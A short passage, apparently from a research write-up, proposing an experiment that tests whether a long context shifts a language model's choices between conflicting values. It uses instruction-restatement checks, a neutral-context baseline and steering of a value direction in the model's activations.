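One experiment could supply several of these links. After a long context, the researcher would ask one copy of the model to restate its instructions, to check for forgetting, and give another copy a new decision in which the same two values conflict, on a subject the context hadn't covered. If the second copy chose differently from a model given an equally long neutral context, imitation and persuasion about the particular case would be less likely explanations. The researcher would then check whether a value direction, validated in both contexts, had shifted when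 the model chose, and whether steering it back restored the original decision.
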